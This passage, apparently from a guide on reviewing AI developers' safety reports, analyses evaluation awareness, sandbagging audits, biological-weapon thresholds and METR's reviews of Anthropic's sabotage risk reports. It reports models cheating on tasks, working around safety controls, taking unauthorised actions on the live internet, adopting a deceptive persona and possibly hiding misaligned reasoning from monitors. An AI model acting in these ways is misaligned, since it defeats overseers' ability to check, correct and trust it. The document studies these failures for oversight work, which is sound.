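The limit applies only to situations like those in the test. Attackers do not choose their requests at random from a developer's test set, and they repeat whatever works. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 show how much the conditions matter. To see whether a model could misbehave too rarely for a test to detect, Anthropic asked it to take a harmless action 1% of the time. In three settings where the model had to manage this without help, it never took the action in 4,000 samples per setting. A model that hit the target would have acted about 40 times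 in each, so the result is strong evidence that Mythos 5.1 could not do as asked in those settings. In two other settings, where the instructions gave it help, it took the action less than 1% of the time. Anthropic adds that acting even more rarely than intended is not reassuring, because a test of fixed size is then less likely to detect the behavior.

### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging

All these calculations assume that the model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can break that assumption. It mainly threatens tests of behaviour, such as whether a model obeys its instructions when nobody seems to be watching. But a model can notice a test and still behave as usual, so awareness alone does not invalidate a result. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, mainly threatens tests of ability because it could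 make a model look less capable than it is.

If a model can tell when it is being tested, good results could be much weaker evidence of how it behaves otherwise. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Of 100 trials without a failure, only ten then provide any information about how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, and the upper limit on its failure rate in those cases rises from 3% to 26%.

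Developers usually measure test awareness by counting how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Across about 4,100 automated investigations, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did this about as often as earlier models. But this measure misses anything the model does not write down. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In one long simulated conversation with a distressed user, the model behaved well throughout, but the translations repeatedly described the exchange as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. In other cases, the model took an unauthorised action even though the translations suggested it thought the situation was fake.

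These findings show that a count of written remarks can be too low, but they do not give a rate either. Anthropic looked mainly at an early version of the model and at transcripts its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the cases are not typical, and the translations may be wrong.

The newest findings from other companies show evaluation awareness increasing. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. Awareness was also much higher in Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with mixed evidence about how much it affected the results, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Neither account gives a percentage. Measurements can also conflict. According to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic found that the model made more remarks about testing than other recent models, but a second set of results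 showed the opposite. Anthropic concluded that the second set was wrong.

To check for sandbagging, Anthropic had a grader model read 500 randomly chosen transcripts from its CB-1 tests and 300 from its cyberattack tests. No transcript scored above 1 on a ten-point scale for signs of it. By the zero-failure bound, transcripts that this grader would flag make up at most about 0.6% of the first group and 1% of the second. The bound covers only sandbagging that the grader can detect, so if the grader catches half of all real cases, the limit on the true rate doubles. Anthropic calls the audit lightweight. The sample also left out the automated CB-2 tests and the sessions with human experts, and those sessions mattered most to Anthropic's biological weapons decision.

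Several kinds of evidence would reassure a reviewer more than a low count of suspicious remarks. The developer could plant known cases of sandbagging among the transcripts and report how many the grader caught. It could compare scores on dangerous tasks with scores on harmless tasks that need similar skills, since an unexplained gap would suggest underperformance. It could run the same behaviour tests in more and less artificial-looking versions and publish the difference in results. It could also compare its predictions with what monitoring finds after release. Anthropic reported such monitoring from its own internal use, which found no sandbagging but did find the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

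### What company reports supported in 2025

In 2025, AI Lab Watch, a website and blog that tracks AI companies' safety practices, examined whether reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic supported the companies' claims that their models lacked dangerous abilities. It concluded that they mostly did not. The main problem was that many scores looked high and the companies rarely explained why such scores were compatible with safety.

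OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on most of its reported biology tests, yet OpenAI concluded, without explaining how, that the model was only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. DeepMind did not make clear whether it thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was weaker than a human expert in biology, or safe even if it was stronger. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons. It based this partly on the model being less capable than Claude Opus 4, which does not show that Sonnet 4 was safe. The companies' cyberattack results had similar gaps, though according to the analysis, DeepMind's scores were low enough to suggest that its models were not dangerous.

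The analysis also collected cases in which better elicitation transformed a result:

- On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor. METR had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The difference between the two testers was ten times the difference between the two models.
- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyberattack tests with better methods, and the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%.
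- DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on an AI research test, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72.

Repeated attempts can explain the last jump. A model that succeeds 15% of the time on a single attempt will succeed at least once in eight independent attempts about 73% of the time (1 − 0.85^8). The success rate over several attempts is the better measure of danger if a user can easily recognise a good answer, while the single-attempt rate may be better if one mistake would ruin the plan.

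The author acknowledged choosing these examples because they were bad, so they cannot show how common poor elicitation was. The author also judged the companies by their public reports, and a company could have had good private reasons for its conclusions. Still, meeting the author's standard would have taken little extra work, because the companies already had the results and only needed to explain how they interpreted them and what would have changed their minds. By that standard, the Mythos 5.1 card is a clear improvement on the 2025 reports because it gives benchmarks for its automated tests and lists the weaknesses behind its decision. It still lacks a trigger for the human exercises.

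### From missing abilities to working safeguards

Within about three months of that analysis, the argument about biological weapons had changed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. They now argued that the models were safe because filters would stop misuse through their products and security would prevent theft of the models' weights.

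This means the developer doesn't have to prove that the model can't do something, but reviewers must check the coverage and strength of the filters instead. For security claims, they also need to know which attackers the company means, because "safe from theft" could refer to a lone criminal or a national intelligence service.

A follow-up by AI Lab Watch examined both kinds of safeguard in 2025. It found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published reasonable outlines of their filters and decent evidence that the filters worked, though not a complete safety case. DeepMind's report contained almost no information about its safeguards. xAI said it had deployed "filters" but did not explain them, and its model still answered some direct requests about chemical weapons. Anthropic's standard for preventing theft of model weights excluded employees who had, or could request, access to the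 systems that handle the weights. Anthropic added this exclusion shortly before the standard took effect. AI Lab Watch considered it a serious gap, because an outsider who hacks an employee's account gains whatever access that employee has.

Reviewers need to check test results about safeguards as carefully as results about abilities. Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) for Fable 5.1. As with any clean red-teaming result, how much this shows depends on how well testers searched.

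Relying on safeguards can also leave readers with less evidence about the model. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the corresponding safeguards are in place. This saves effort, but if the safeguards fail, nobody outside the company will have a good estimate of how much harm the model could do.

CB-2 falls between the two kinds of argument. When Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had not reached the threshold, it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added extra safeguards anyway, and did the same for Fable 5.1. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that many real decisions now involve unclear cases like these, where the official threshold does not explain what the company does. It proposes intermediate levels based on how far a model removes particular obstacles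 to building a weapon, which would give reviewers something definite to check before a model reached the final threshold.

Reviewers still need to check Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace rare experts, even though the model has extra safeguards. Vetted scientists can use it with looser biological safeguards than the public gets. For those users, safety depends on the vetting and on that claim being correct.

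### The review of Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, a short outside review examined that claim using only public evidence. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the model probably did not reach CB-2, but thought the evidence was too thin to rely on for more powerful models.

Anthropic's evidence came mainly from people who worked with the model. Experts rated how much it helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, where 3 is comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and 4 to a world-leading one. The biologists gave a median rating of 2. Two of the three chemistry experts gave the model a 3, and the third gave it a 0. No expert gave it a 4. Anthropic also listed four weaknesses that it considered disqualifying: the model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misrepresented earlier research, and gave estimates and plans that did not fit practical constraints.

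The reviewers' first objection was that this evidence depended on the subjective ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts. The zero-failure bound supports this objection. If none of three randomly chosen experts gives a 4, up to 63% of all such experts might still give one. With ten experts, the limit is 26%. The chemistry ratings ranged from 0 to 3, which also suggests that the result depends heavily on the rater. Anthropic's written list of weaknesses is better evidence than the ratings, because each weakness came up repeatedly and an outside expert could look for it in the same model.

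The second objection concerned elicitation in the biological design test with the 57 human participants. The participants had up to two or three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens. Those tokens would cost about $50 at Fable 5.1's prices, and the reviewers put a suitable scientist's pay at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. (Wages and tokens give a ratio of 6 to 15, before counting the computing hardware the model used.) The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the budget, show how scores changed with it, or justify the limit.

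The request is reasonable, but the objection only slightly weakens the conclusion. The model had already beaten Anthropic's first benchmark on this test and roughly matched the best human participants, and Anthropic had decided that even a high score would not be enough for CB-2. In a second version of the test, the model had 24 hours, twice as many tokens and earlier graded attempts to learn from, and it improved on every measure. This suggests it had not reached its limit in the first version, though the extra budget may not be the reason. The doubt about the helpful-only version is more serious, because the decisive human exercises relied on it.

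The reviewers were most concerned that no outside organisation had checked the conclusion. Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess other risks, and METR had tested the model's ability to automate AI research. The card discloses no comparable assessment for chemical and biological weapons. Outside experts took part in Anthropic's exercises, and outside organisations built and graded some of the tests, but supplying evidence is different from judging whether all of it supports the decision. The reviewers wanted a third party to see the non-public data, ask further questions and publish its own conclusion, as SecureBio had done for Anthropic's August risk report. They also noted that Anthropic seemed to have introduced no new automated CB-2 test since May.

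The review did not discuss the evidence that least fits Anthropic's conclusion. In a planning exercise on a defensive problem, two teams with specialists in the subject competed against three teams of general biologists, and all five used the model. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and its partner in the exercise agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, though the specialists kept a modest edge. CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise, so a reviewer should ask why this result did not count for more.

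Anthropic could fairly reply that these specialists were not world-leading and the problem was not a weapon. The exercise was also too small to settle much. If all five teams were equally good, the two specialist teams would still take the top two places one time in ten, so even the clearest possible win for the specialists would have been weak evidence. The card also reports no team that worked without the model. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it, but their opinion is much weaker evidence than a comparison would be.

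Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the review. Three weeks after releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its next model, Claude Opus 5.5. The *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the disqualifying weaknesses. SecureBio's appointment as an outside evaluator in October partly answers the third objection.

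The November card for Mythos 5.2 reported exercises in two scenarios, each with 16 participants and a 16-hour limit. Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have finished in time without the model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again found persistent failures of judgement. thezvi agreed that the model had not reached CB-2 but was not convinced that this method would give advance warning of a model that does.

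## Verifying facts that outsiders cannot see

A safety argument often depends on facts that only the developer can check, such as how it trained a model or what its monitors caught. A reviewer who finds no fault in the reasoning still has to decide whether to believe the developer's claims. A developer can support these claims in several ways, some much more convincing than others.

### Five ways to back a factual claim

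The table runs from the weakest method to the strongest.

| Method | What it can catch | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion: the developer states the fact in its document | Contradictions with public facts or with another part of the document | Almost any other mistake or lie | None |
| Written confirmation: the developer answers a specific question | Vague wording, omissions, and mistakes that someone notices while preparing the answer | Mistakes that the person answering shares; deliberate lies | Some staff time |
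| Staff interview: the reviewer questions the people who did the work | Official answers that those people know to be wrong | Anything they don't know or are afraid to mention | Staff time and a promise of confidentiality |
| Inspection: the reviewer reads records or raw transcripts | Miscounts, selective summaries and faulty memories | Events nobody recorded; records the developer withheld or altered | Long hours of reading and access to secrets |
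| Reproduction: the reviewer repeats the test or calculation | Errors in the developer's procedure; invented results | Flaws in a method that both sides use; past events | Access to the model, computing power and skilled staff |

Evidence further down the table is harder to fake. One person can write a false sentence in a report, but false interviews require several employees to tell the same story, and false records require forgery. The order is only a rule of thumb, because an engineer who speaks freely may reveal more than transcripts that the developer picked. Reviewers also cannot check some facts by reproduction, because none can afford to repeat the training of a frontier model.

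A small error in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows why reviewers should check the data behind a summary. The report relied partly on a survey of 16 employees about whether AI could replace researchers. METR, which had seen non-public material, found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, which in a survey that small is about 6% of the total.

Records can be incomplete too. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on conversations between its models and the outside contractors giving feedback on them. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had this access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also kept these conversations out of the logs that staff would review, so a reviewer who checked only those logs would have found nothing wrong.

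Anthropic had to go back to the raw conversations and search them with one of its models. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that similar problems it did not know about were now more likely.

### METR's pilot review of Anthropic

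METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report used most of these methods. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft and opened a shared chat channel. Anthropic argued in the draft that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe.

METR received the unredacted draft, an internal critique of it, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below its threshold for dangerous autonomy. Anthropic also let METR speak to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model, so METR could hear about that version from people outside Anthropic.

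METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, which asks a developer to confirm or deny a reviewer's assumptions in writing. METR listed ten assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on and asked for a brief explanation of each answer. For example, Anthropic had to say whether it had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, whether anyone had seen the model underperform on purpose, and whether METR's access was good enough to get the model's best performance. METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

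METR wanted to test the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, since someone who has read the official answer may repeat it. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. METR managed to interview only one employee before publication, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist.

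One interview is weak evidence. If one in ten of the relevant employees knew that an answer was wrong, interviewing one at random would reveal the problem 10% of the time, and interviewing ten would reveal it 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). Volunteers are not a random sample, because employees with something awkward to say may be more or less willing than others to come forward.

METR also asked for more detail on five subjects.

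| Subject | What happened |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the monitors that look for misbehaviour | Anthropic shared evidence. METR considered testing the monitors with its own collection of AI misbehaviour, but the examples did not match what the monitors were looking for. |
| A "deceptive AI" persona that early versions of Opus 4 sometimes adopted | Anthropic shared evidence about the persona and its attempts to remove it. |
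| Growth in effective computing power between models | Anthropic explained some of its method. METR could not verify the estimates. |
| Training pressure on the model's written reasoning | Anthropic investigated, found that its first answer might be wrong and revised its report. |
| Whistleblowing about the report or the documents it relied on | Anthropic said that it had received no reports of the kind METR asked about. |

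METR later got closer to testing the monitors directly. According to thezvi's account of the August 2026 risk report, a METR staff member attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

### The answer that changed

Anthropic's monitors read Opus 4's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and the sabotage report relied heavily on this text. One of the report's three main claims was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and Anthropic monitored the written reasoning in some form in all three of its tests of covert sabotage. But if training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may stop writing them down and still act on them, so innocent-looking reasoning is then weaker evidence that the model is safe.

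METR's checklist therefore included the assumption that Anthropic had not directly penalised the model for reasoning about deception, deliberate underperformance or other misaligned behaviour. Anthropic first said that training pressure on the reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and rewrote parts of its report.

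In the final version, Anthropic (2025) states that training "likely disincentivized these models from revealing harmful information" in their written reasoning. It blames "internal miscommunications" that became clear only in response to METR's questions. Anthropic had no strict policy against this kind of pressure, but had moved away from it in the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) credits the drafting and the reviews with supporting changes to how the company trains its models.

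The correction did not overturn the report's conclusion. METR became slightly less confident because it thought Opus 4 could in theory reason about misaligned goals without writing that reasoning down. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

METR got this correction by asking one more question, without reading any training records itself. This took little effort, but METR had to rely on how well Anthropic had searched its own records. Readers also never learned how much pressure there had been.

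Anthropic later published figures on a related problem in newer models. According to thezvi, it discovered in 2026 that the part of its training system that scored the models' work had accidentally had access to their written reasoning. This affected an estimated 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and 5.1% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic admitted that it had believed almost all such leaks were removed before it found more.

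A reviewer who read a sample of the records could easily have missed a leak this rare. If 0.2% of episodes were affected, a random sample of 100 would contain none 82% of the time (0.998^100). A reviewer who could recognise an affected episode on sight would need to read about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of finding one. If 5.1% were affected, 58 would be enough. For rare faults, the reviewer should ask the developer to search all its records with software and explain how the search worked.

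### The estimate METR could not check

Effective computing power is the amount of computing a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without improving its methods. Anthropic used an estimate of this amount to help show that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that the company had more experience with.

Such an estimate multiplies the growth in actual computing by an efficiency factor for better methods. A developer that used three times as much computing as before and believes its methods are twice as efficient would report a sixfold increase. If the true efficiency factor could be anywhere from 1 to 4, the true increase could be from threefold to twelvefold. A reviewer could check the amount of computing against the developer's records, but the efficiency factor comes from the developer's own experiments. Checking it independently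 would require access to secret training methods and enough computing power to repeat those experiments.

Anthropic at first told METR only a little about its method. It later explained how it had estimated the efficiency factors and shared details on whether Opus 4's final score on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing software bugs, was consistent with predictions made early in one stage of training. A good match would make an unexpected jump in ability less likely, but Anthropic supplied both the predictions and the score. METR reported that it could not directly verify the estimates.

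METR could also judge the model's capability by how long a software task Opus 4 could complete, which it had already measured. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need. This result did not depend on Anthropic's estimate of computing power. Reviewers who cannot verify a fact can often look for different evidence for the same conclusion. This is harder for training pressure, because testing a finished model does not directly reveal which reasoning the developer penalised.

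### Why an honest answer can be wrong

METR had used an earlier assurance checklist with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025. That checklist supported METR's own test results rather than a report by the developer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's abilities were not misleading. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and revealed many cases of the model cheating on tasks.

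Readers could see only part of each checklist. For GPT-5, METR withheld some details and the specific wording, although Sato, who answered questions about the evaluation on LessWrong, said that no redaction affected the conclusions. For Anthropic, METR published the assumptions but could not publish the answers. Readers need both the exact questions and the answers to know what a developer confirmed.

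METR has since replaced the checklist with a questionnaire it wrote for its Frontier Risk Report. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI updated its answers to the key claims and gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). The update was necessary because answers about one model may not hold for the next.

Nothing in the Anthropic case suggests that anyone lied about training pressure. The company investigated and published a corrected answer. An honest answer can be wrong because the person giving it doesn't know what another team did, because the developer and the reviewer understand a word such as "negligible" differently, or, often, because nobody has looked for the problem.

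Five of the ten assumptions on METR's checklist concern what the developer knows or has observed. One is that there are "no known reasons" to think test results would be unusually misleading. A developer that had never looked for such reasons could honestly confirm this. For the assumption about deliberate underperformance, METR guarded against this problem by also requiring that the developer ran monitoring that should have detected such behavior. The other four would be stronger with a similar requirement.

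A developer's honest denial of a fault is weak evidence if the developer could easily have missed the fault, but much stronger after a thorough search. If the developer first runs a search that finds 90% of such faults, its denial is ten times as likely when there is no fault as when there is one. A reviewer should therefore always ask how the developer checked.

After Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked in 2026 whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, an outside company involved in the tests, had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. It also asked whether anyone had collected network logs and who was responsible for reading them. A statement that nobody noticed anything would mean little if nobody had collected or read the logs. In a follow-up letter, the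 office complained that Anthropic's first reply had not addressed the question about earlier activity. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it plans an independent review of the incidents with METR.

A correct answer can also go out of date. The "deceptive AI" persona that METR asked about in 2025 probably arose because Opus 4 had trained on published transcripts from one of Anthropic's experiments. Anthropic described measures that had largely eliminated it. In 2026 the company discovered that it had trained later models on many of the same transcripts. As thezvi reports, people had copied the files to other websites before Anthropic added markers to keep them out of training data. A filter that should have caught the copies had been set up wrongly for several generations of models, and no one had noticed. Reviewers should therefore repeat their questions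 for each new model.

### What anyone can check from outside

Outsiders can rerun some tests without the developer's help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* reports that METR evaluated two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without DeepSeek's involvement. This is harder when a developer controls all access to its model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that testers struggled with Claude Fable 5 because its safeguards refused some questions or passed them to an older model. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that the older model took over on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. On a simple test, a tester who counted those tasks as failures could report a score up to 8 percentage points lower than one who accepted the older model's answers. Independent testers could not evaluate Mythos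 5, the less restricted version, because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, examined what outsiders could verify in the card. Simula's researchers compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models. They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, because these depended on internal software, private scoring methods, large computing budgets or settings that customers could not use. Outsiders therefore have to take these results on trust, however precise the scores. The researchers noted that other leading developers had similar practices and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about some subjects.

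Simula also compared successive cards and found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination. Contamination occurs when a model trains on material from its own tests, which can raise its scores. Anthropic had also added a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Hidden safeguards make independent tests hard to interpret, because a low score could reflect either the safeguard or the model's real ability. Anthropic later revised the card to describe a safeguard that hands the request to an older model instead.

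Different versions of the same card can also be informative. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the Fable 5 card, which had called the risk from misalignment "low" when the detailed section called it "very low". It also admitted that the card described a change to one test's grading that it had not yet made when it produced the published scores. An outsider who followed the original description might have got a different score and not known why. In the card for Fable 5.1, published in September, Anthropic rated the same risk as "low" and explained that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

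Government institutes can sometimes test models that the public cannot use. According to Simula, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this result in its model card, but Simula's researchers complained that the company had reported this and other safety setbacks quietly beneath a reassuring headline. They called this the clearest sign that the card presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

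Simula's summary does not give the underlying rates, which would make the criticism easier to judge. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and a rise from 5% to 35% are both sevenfold, but the second would be a much more serious problem. In the card's own summary, Anthropic also acknowledged one of the other setbacks, in how the model handles conversations about self-harm.

A government institute provides a stronger check if it can publish its findings itself, because readers can then see them whether or not the developer includes them in a system card. In August 2026 the British institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests, which Anthropic acknowledged.

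### Checks from inside the company

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviews the company's risk reports internally. Two members, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote the team's review of the pilot sabotage report. Like METR, they agreed with the overall risk assessment but doubted some of the arguments and evidence, according to Bowman and colleagues. The main authors largely agreed with both reviews but did not endorse every concern. The team and technical employees more broadly can read redacted text, and Anthropic kept this arrangement for its 2026 report on Mythos Preview.

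An internal team knows the company's systems and can ask colleagues for information without negotiating access. But its members work for the company whose conclusions they are checking, and they may share their colleagues' assumptions. In the pilot, the confusion about training pressure emerged only because METR asked questions, even though the internal team could read the full report. METR also benefited from seeing the team's draft review, which showed where Anthropic's own experts had doubts. Routinely sharing such drafts with external reviewers seems worthwhile.

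Whistleblowing is another internal check. Anthropic told METR that its whistleblowing policies covered the risk report and that it had received no reports of sabotage-related failures to follow its safety framework. A credible report would have been strong evidence of a problem, but the lack of reports is much weaker evidence that there is none. Employees can't report a mistake they haven't noticed, which is probably why nobody reported the mistake about training pressure. They may also distrust the process. A reviewer should ask how many employees with relevant knowledge have read the developer's answers, and whether they can contact the reviewer without going through their managers.

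For the August 2026 risk report, Anthropic also asked Claude Mythos 5 to check whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented what the company knew, or omitted or redacted too much of it. The model could read internal chat channels, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes, The Next Web reported. Claude noted at the start that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, then described the section as candid and largely faithful.

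It also made three criticisms:

- One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- Anthropic relied on a method for keeping certain data out of training that had repeatedly failed, and some test material had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, although it could have published a less detailed version.

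Claude added that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the official risk level. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time. It published the report anyway, with Claude's review attached.

Claude's criticisms are more useful than its praise. Anyone with access to the records can check whether a data filter failed, no matter who first pointed it out. Claude's general approval is harder to rely on, because the section it reviewed was about whether Claude models can be trusted. If they could not be trusted, a reassuring review from one of them would be very weak evidence. Anthropic also chose the question and the records Claude could read.

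An AI reviewer can search far more material in half an hour than a person could, so it could help external reviewers as well as the company. Anthropic could test Claude as a reviewer by inserting known errors into a copy of a draft, then publish the share that Claude finds. Anthropic could also let an outside organisation such as METR choose the questions Claude is asked and inspect the records behind each answer.

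## Grading the findings and what developers do with them

A reviewer who has checked a document's contents, reasoning, tests and facts may have dozens of objections, many of them trivial. Readers need to know which ones matter and whether the document's conclusion still holds. METR used much the same grading system in three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and May 2026. These reviews also give some evidence of what a developer does after criticism.

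### Three judgements on each claim

METR picks out the main claims in a report and makes three separate judgements about each.

| Judgement | What METR considers | Grades used so far |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of information | Whether the developer explains its evidence clearly, or leaves ambiguities that it could easily resolve by sharing more | Sufficient; significant issues |
| Analytical rigour | Whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether the developer is realistic about the strength of its evidence | Sufficient; significant issues |
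| Agreement | Whether METR thinks strong evidence supports the claim, in the report or anywhere else | Agree; mostly agree; uncertain |

METR also grades each objection by its effect on the report's main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change that conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the conclusion. A critical issue is likely to affect the conclusion, and METR has not yet recorded one in these reviews. A claim's grade depends on its worst issue, so a claim with five minor issues still counts as sufficient. In the 2025 pilot, METR called the middle grade "non-critical", which made real weaknesses sound harmless. It later adopted the clearer label "significant issue(s)".

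A single overall mark would hide what the developer needs to do. A developer with good but badly explained evidence can fix its report by publishing more, while one with weak but clearly explained evidence needs new experiments. Averaging the grades for evidence and explanation could give both developers the same mark.

Reviewers have to grade their agreement with a claim separately from the reasoning behind it, because they may know things that the developer did not cite. For example, a developer might argue carefully that a model lacks some ability, based on every test available in May, and an outsider might then demonstrate that ability in June. The reviewer should now reject the claim but has no reason to mark down the reasoning. Poorly supported claims also sometimes turn out to be true.

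### The review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report

In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But METR also listed 8 significant and 15 minor issues in the first version of Anthropic's report it received. Anthropic had examined eight routes to harm and made four claims that applied to all of them.

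| Claim, in short | Analytical rigour | Information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Significant issues | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Sufficient | Uncertain |
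| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under current safeguards | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The overall risk is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

METR graded the information as sufficient throughout, and its main complaint was about the reasoning. The most worrying grade was "uncertain", which METR gave to the claim about hiding misaligned goals. The alignment assessment combined simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internal workings, monitoring of early use and outside testing. Finding nothing in such an assessment is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden what the assessors were looking for. METR expected the model to recognise many of the scenarios as artificial, and thought Anthropic had not studied closely enough how this evaluation awareness affected the results.

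METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. In its own tests of how long a task the models could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did. The comparison is loose because METR used different software and checks for the two models. Cheating on a programming task is far less serious than secretly pursuing a dangerous goal, but an assessment that misses small faults may miss larger ones too.

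METR could be uncertain about this claim and still accept the conclusion because the claim concerns only one of several barriers to harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model has a 5% chance of having dangerous goals, a 10% chance of hiding them from the assessment if it has them, and a 2% chance of then causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.01%. Raising the chance of hiding the goals to 50% makes the risk five times as high, but still only 0.05%, although a model that is good at hiding its goals is probably also better at causing harm. The same uncertainty would matter much more if the other barriers were weaker.

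METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for one of those barriers, the limit on the model's abilities. The main evidence was the survey of 16 employees, none of whom said in their final answers that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR pointed out that three had at first said this was likely within three months, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five, and METR worried that this might have pressured them to change their answers. METR recommended replacing the survey with more rigorous tests, which it thought were still feasible. It also complained that Anthropic had made few predictions about which long tasks the model could complete, so there was little for anyone to prove wrong.

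METR relied partly on the weeks of public use without a major incident or a dramatic new demonstration of ability. Those weeks are better evidence about what the model can do than about its goals. Users who discovered a startling new ability would probably talk about it, but people outside Anthropic might never hear about subtle sabotage of its safety research. Suppose a dangerous model had a 20% chance of causing a visible incident within five weeks, and a safe model had no chance of causing one. Five weeks without a visible incident would then be only 1.25 times (1/0.8) as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one.

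### A test with problems

Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention when told to do so, and called this concerning. In the system card, it treated one result from the SHADE-Arena test as an approximate upper limit on the model's performance. During the review, Anthropic privately told METR that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower than reported.

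METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed faults in Anthropic's other experiments. It also thought that further training could raise the score, so the result might not be an upper limit. METR graded the matter as a minor issue.

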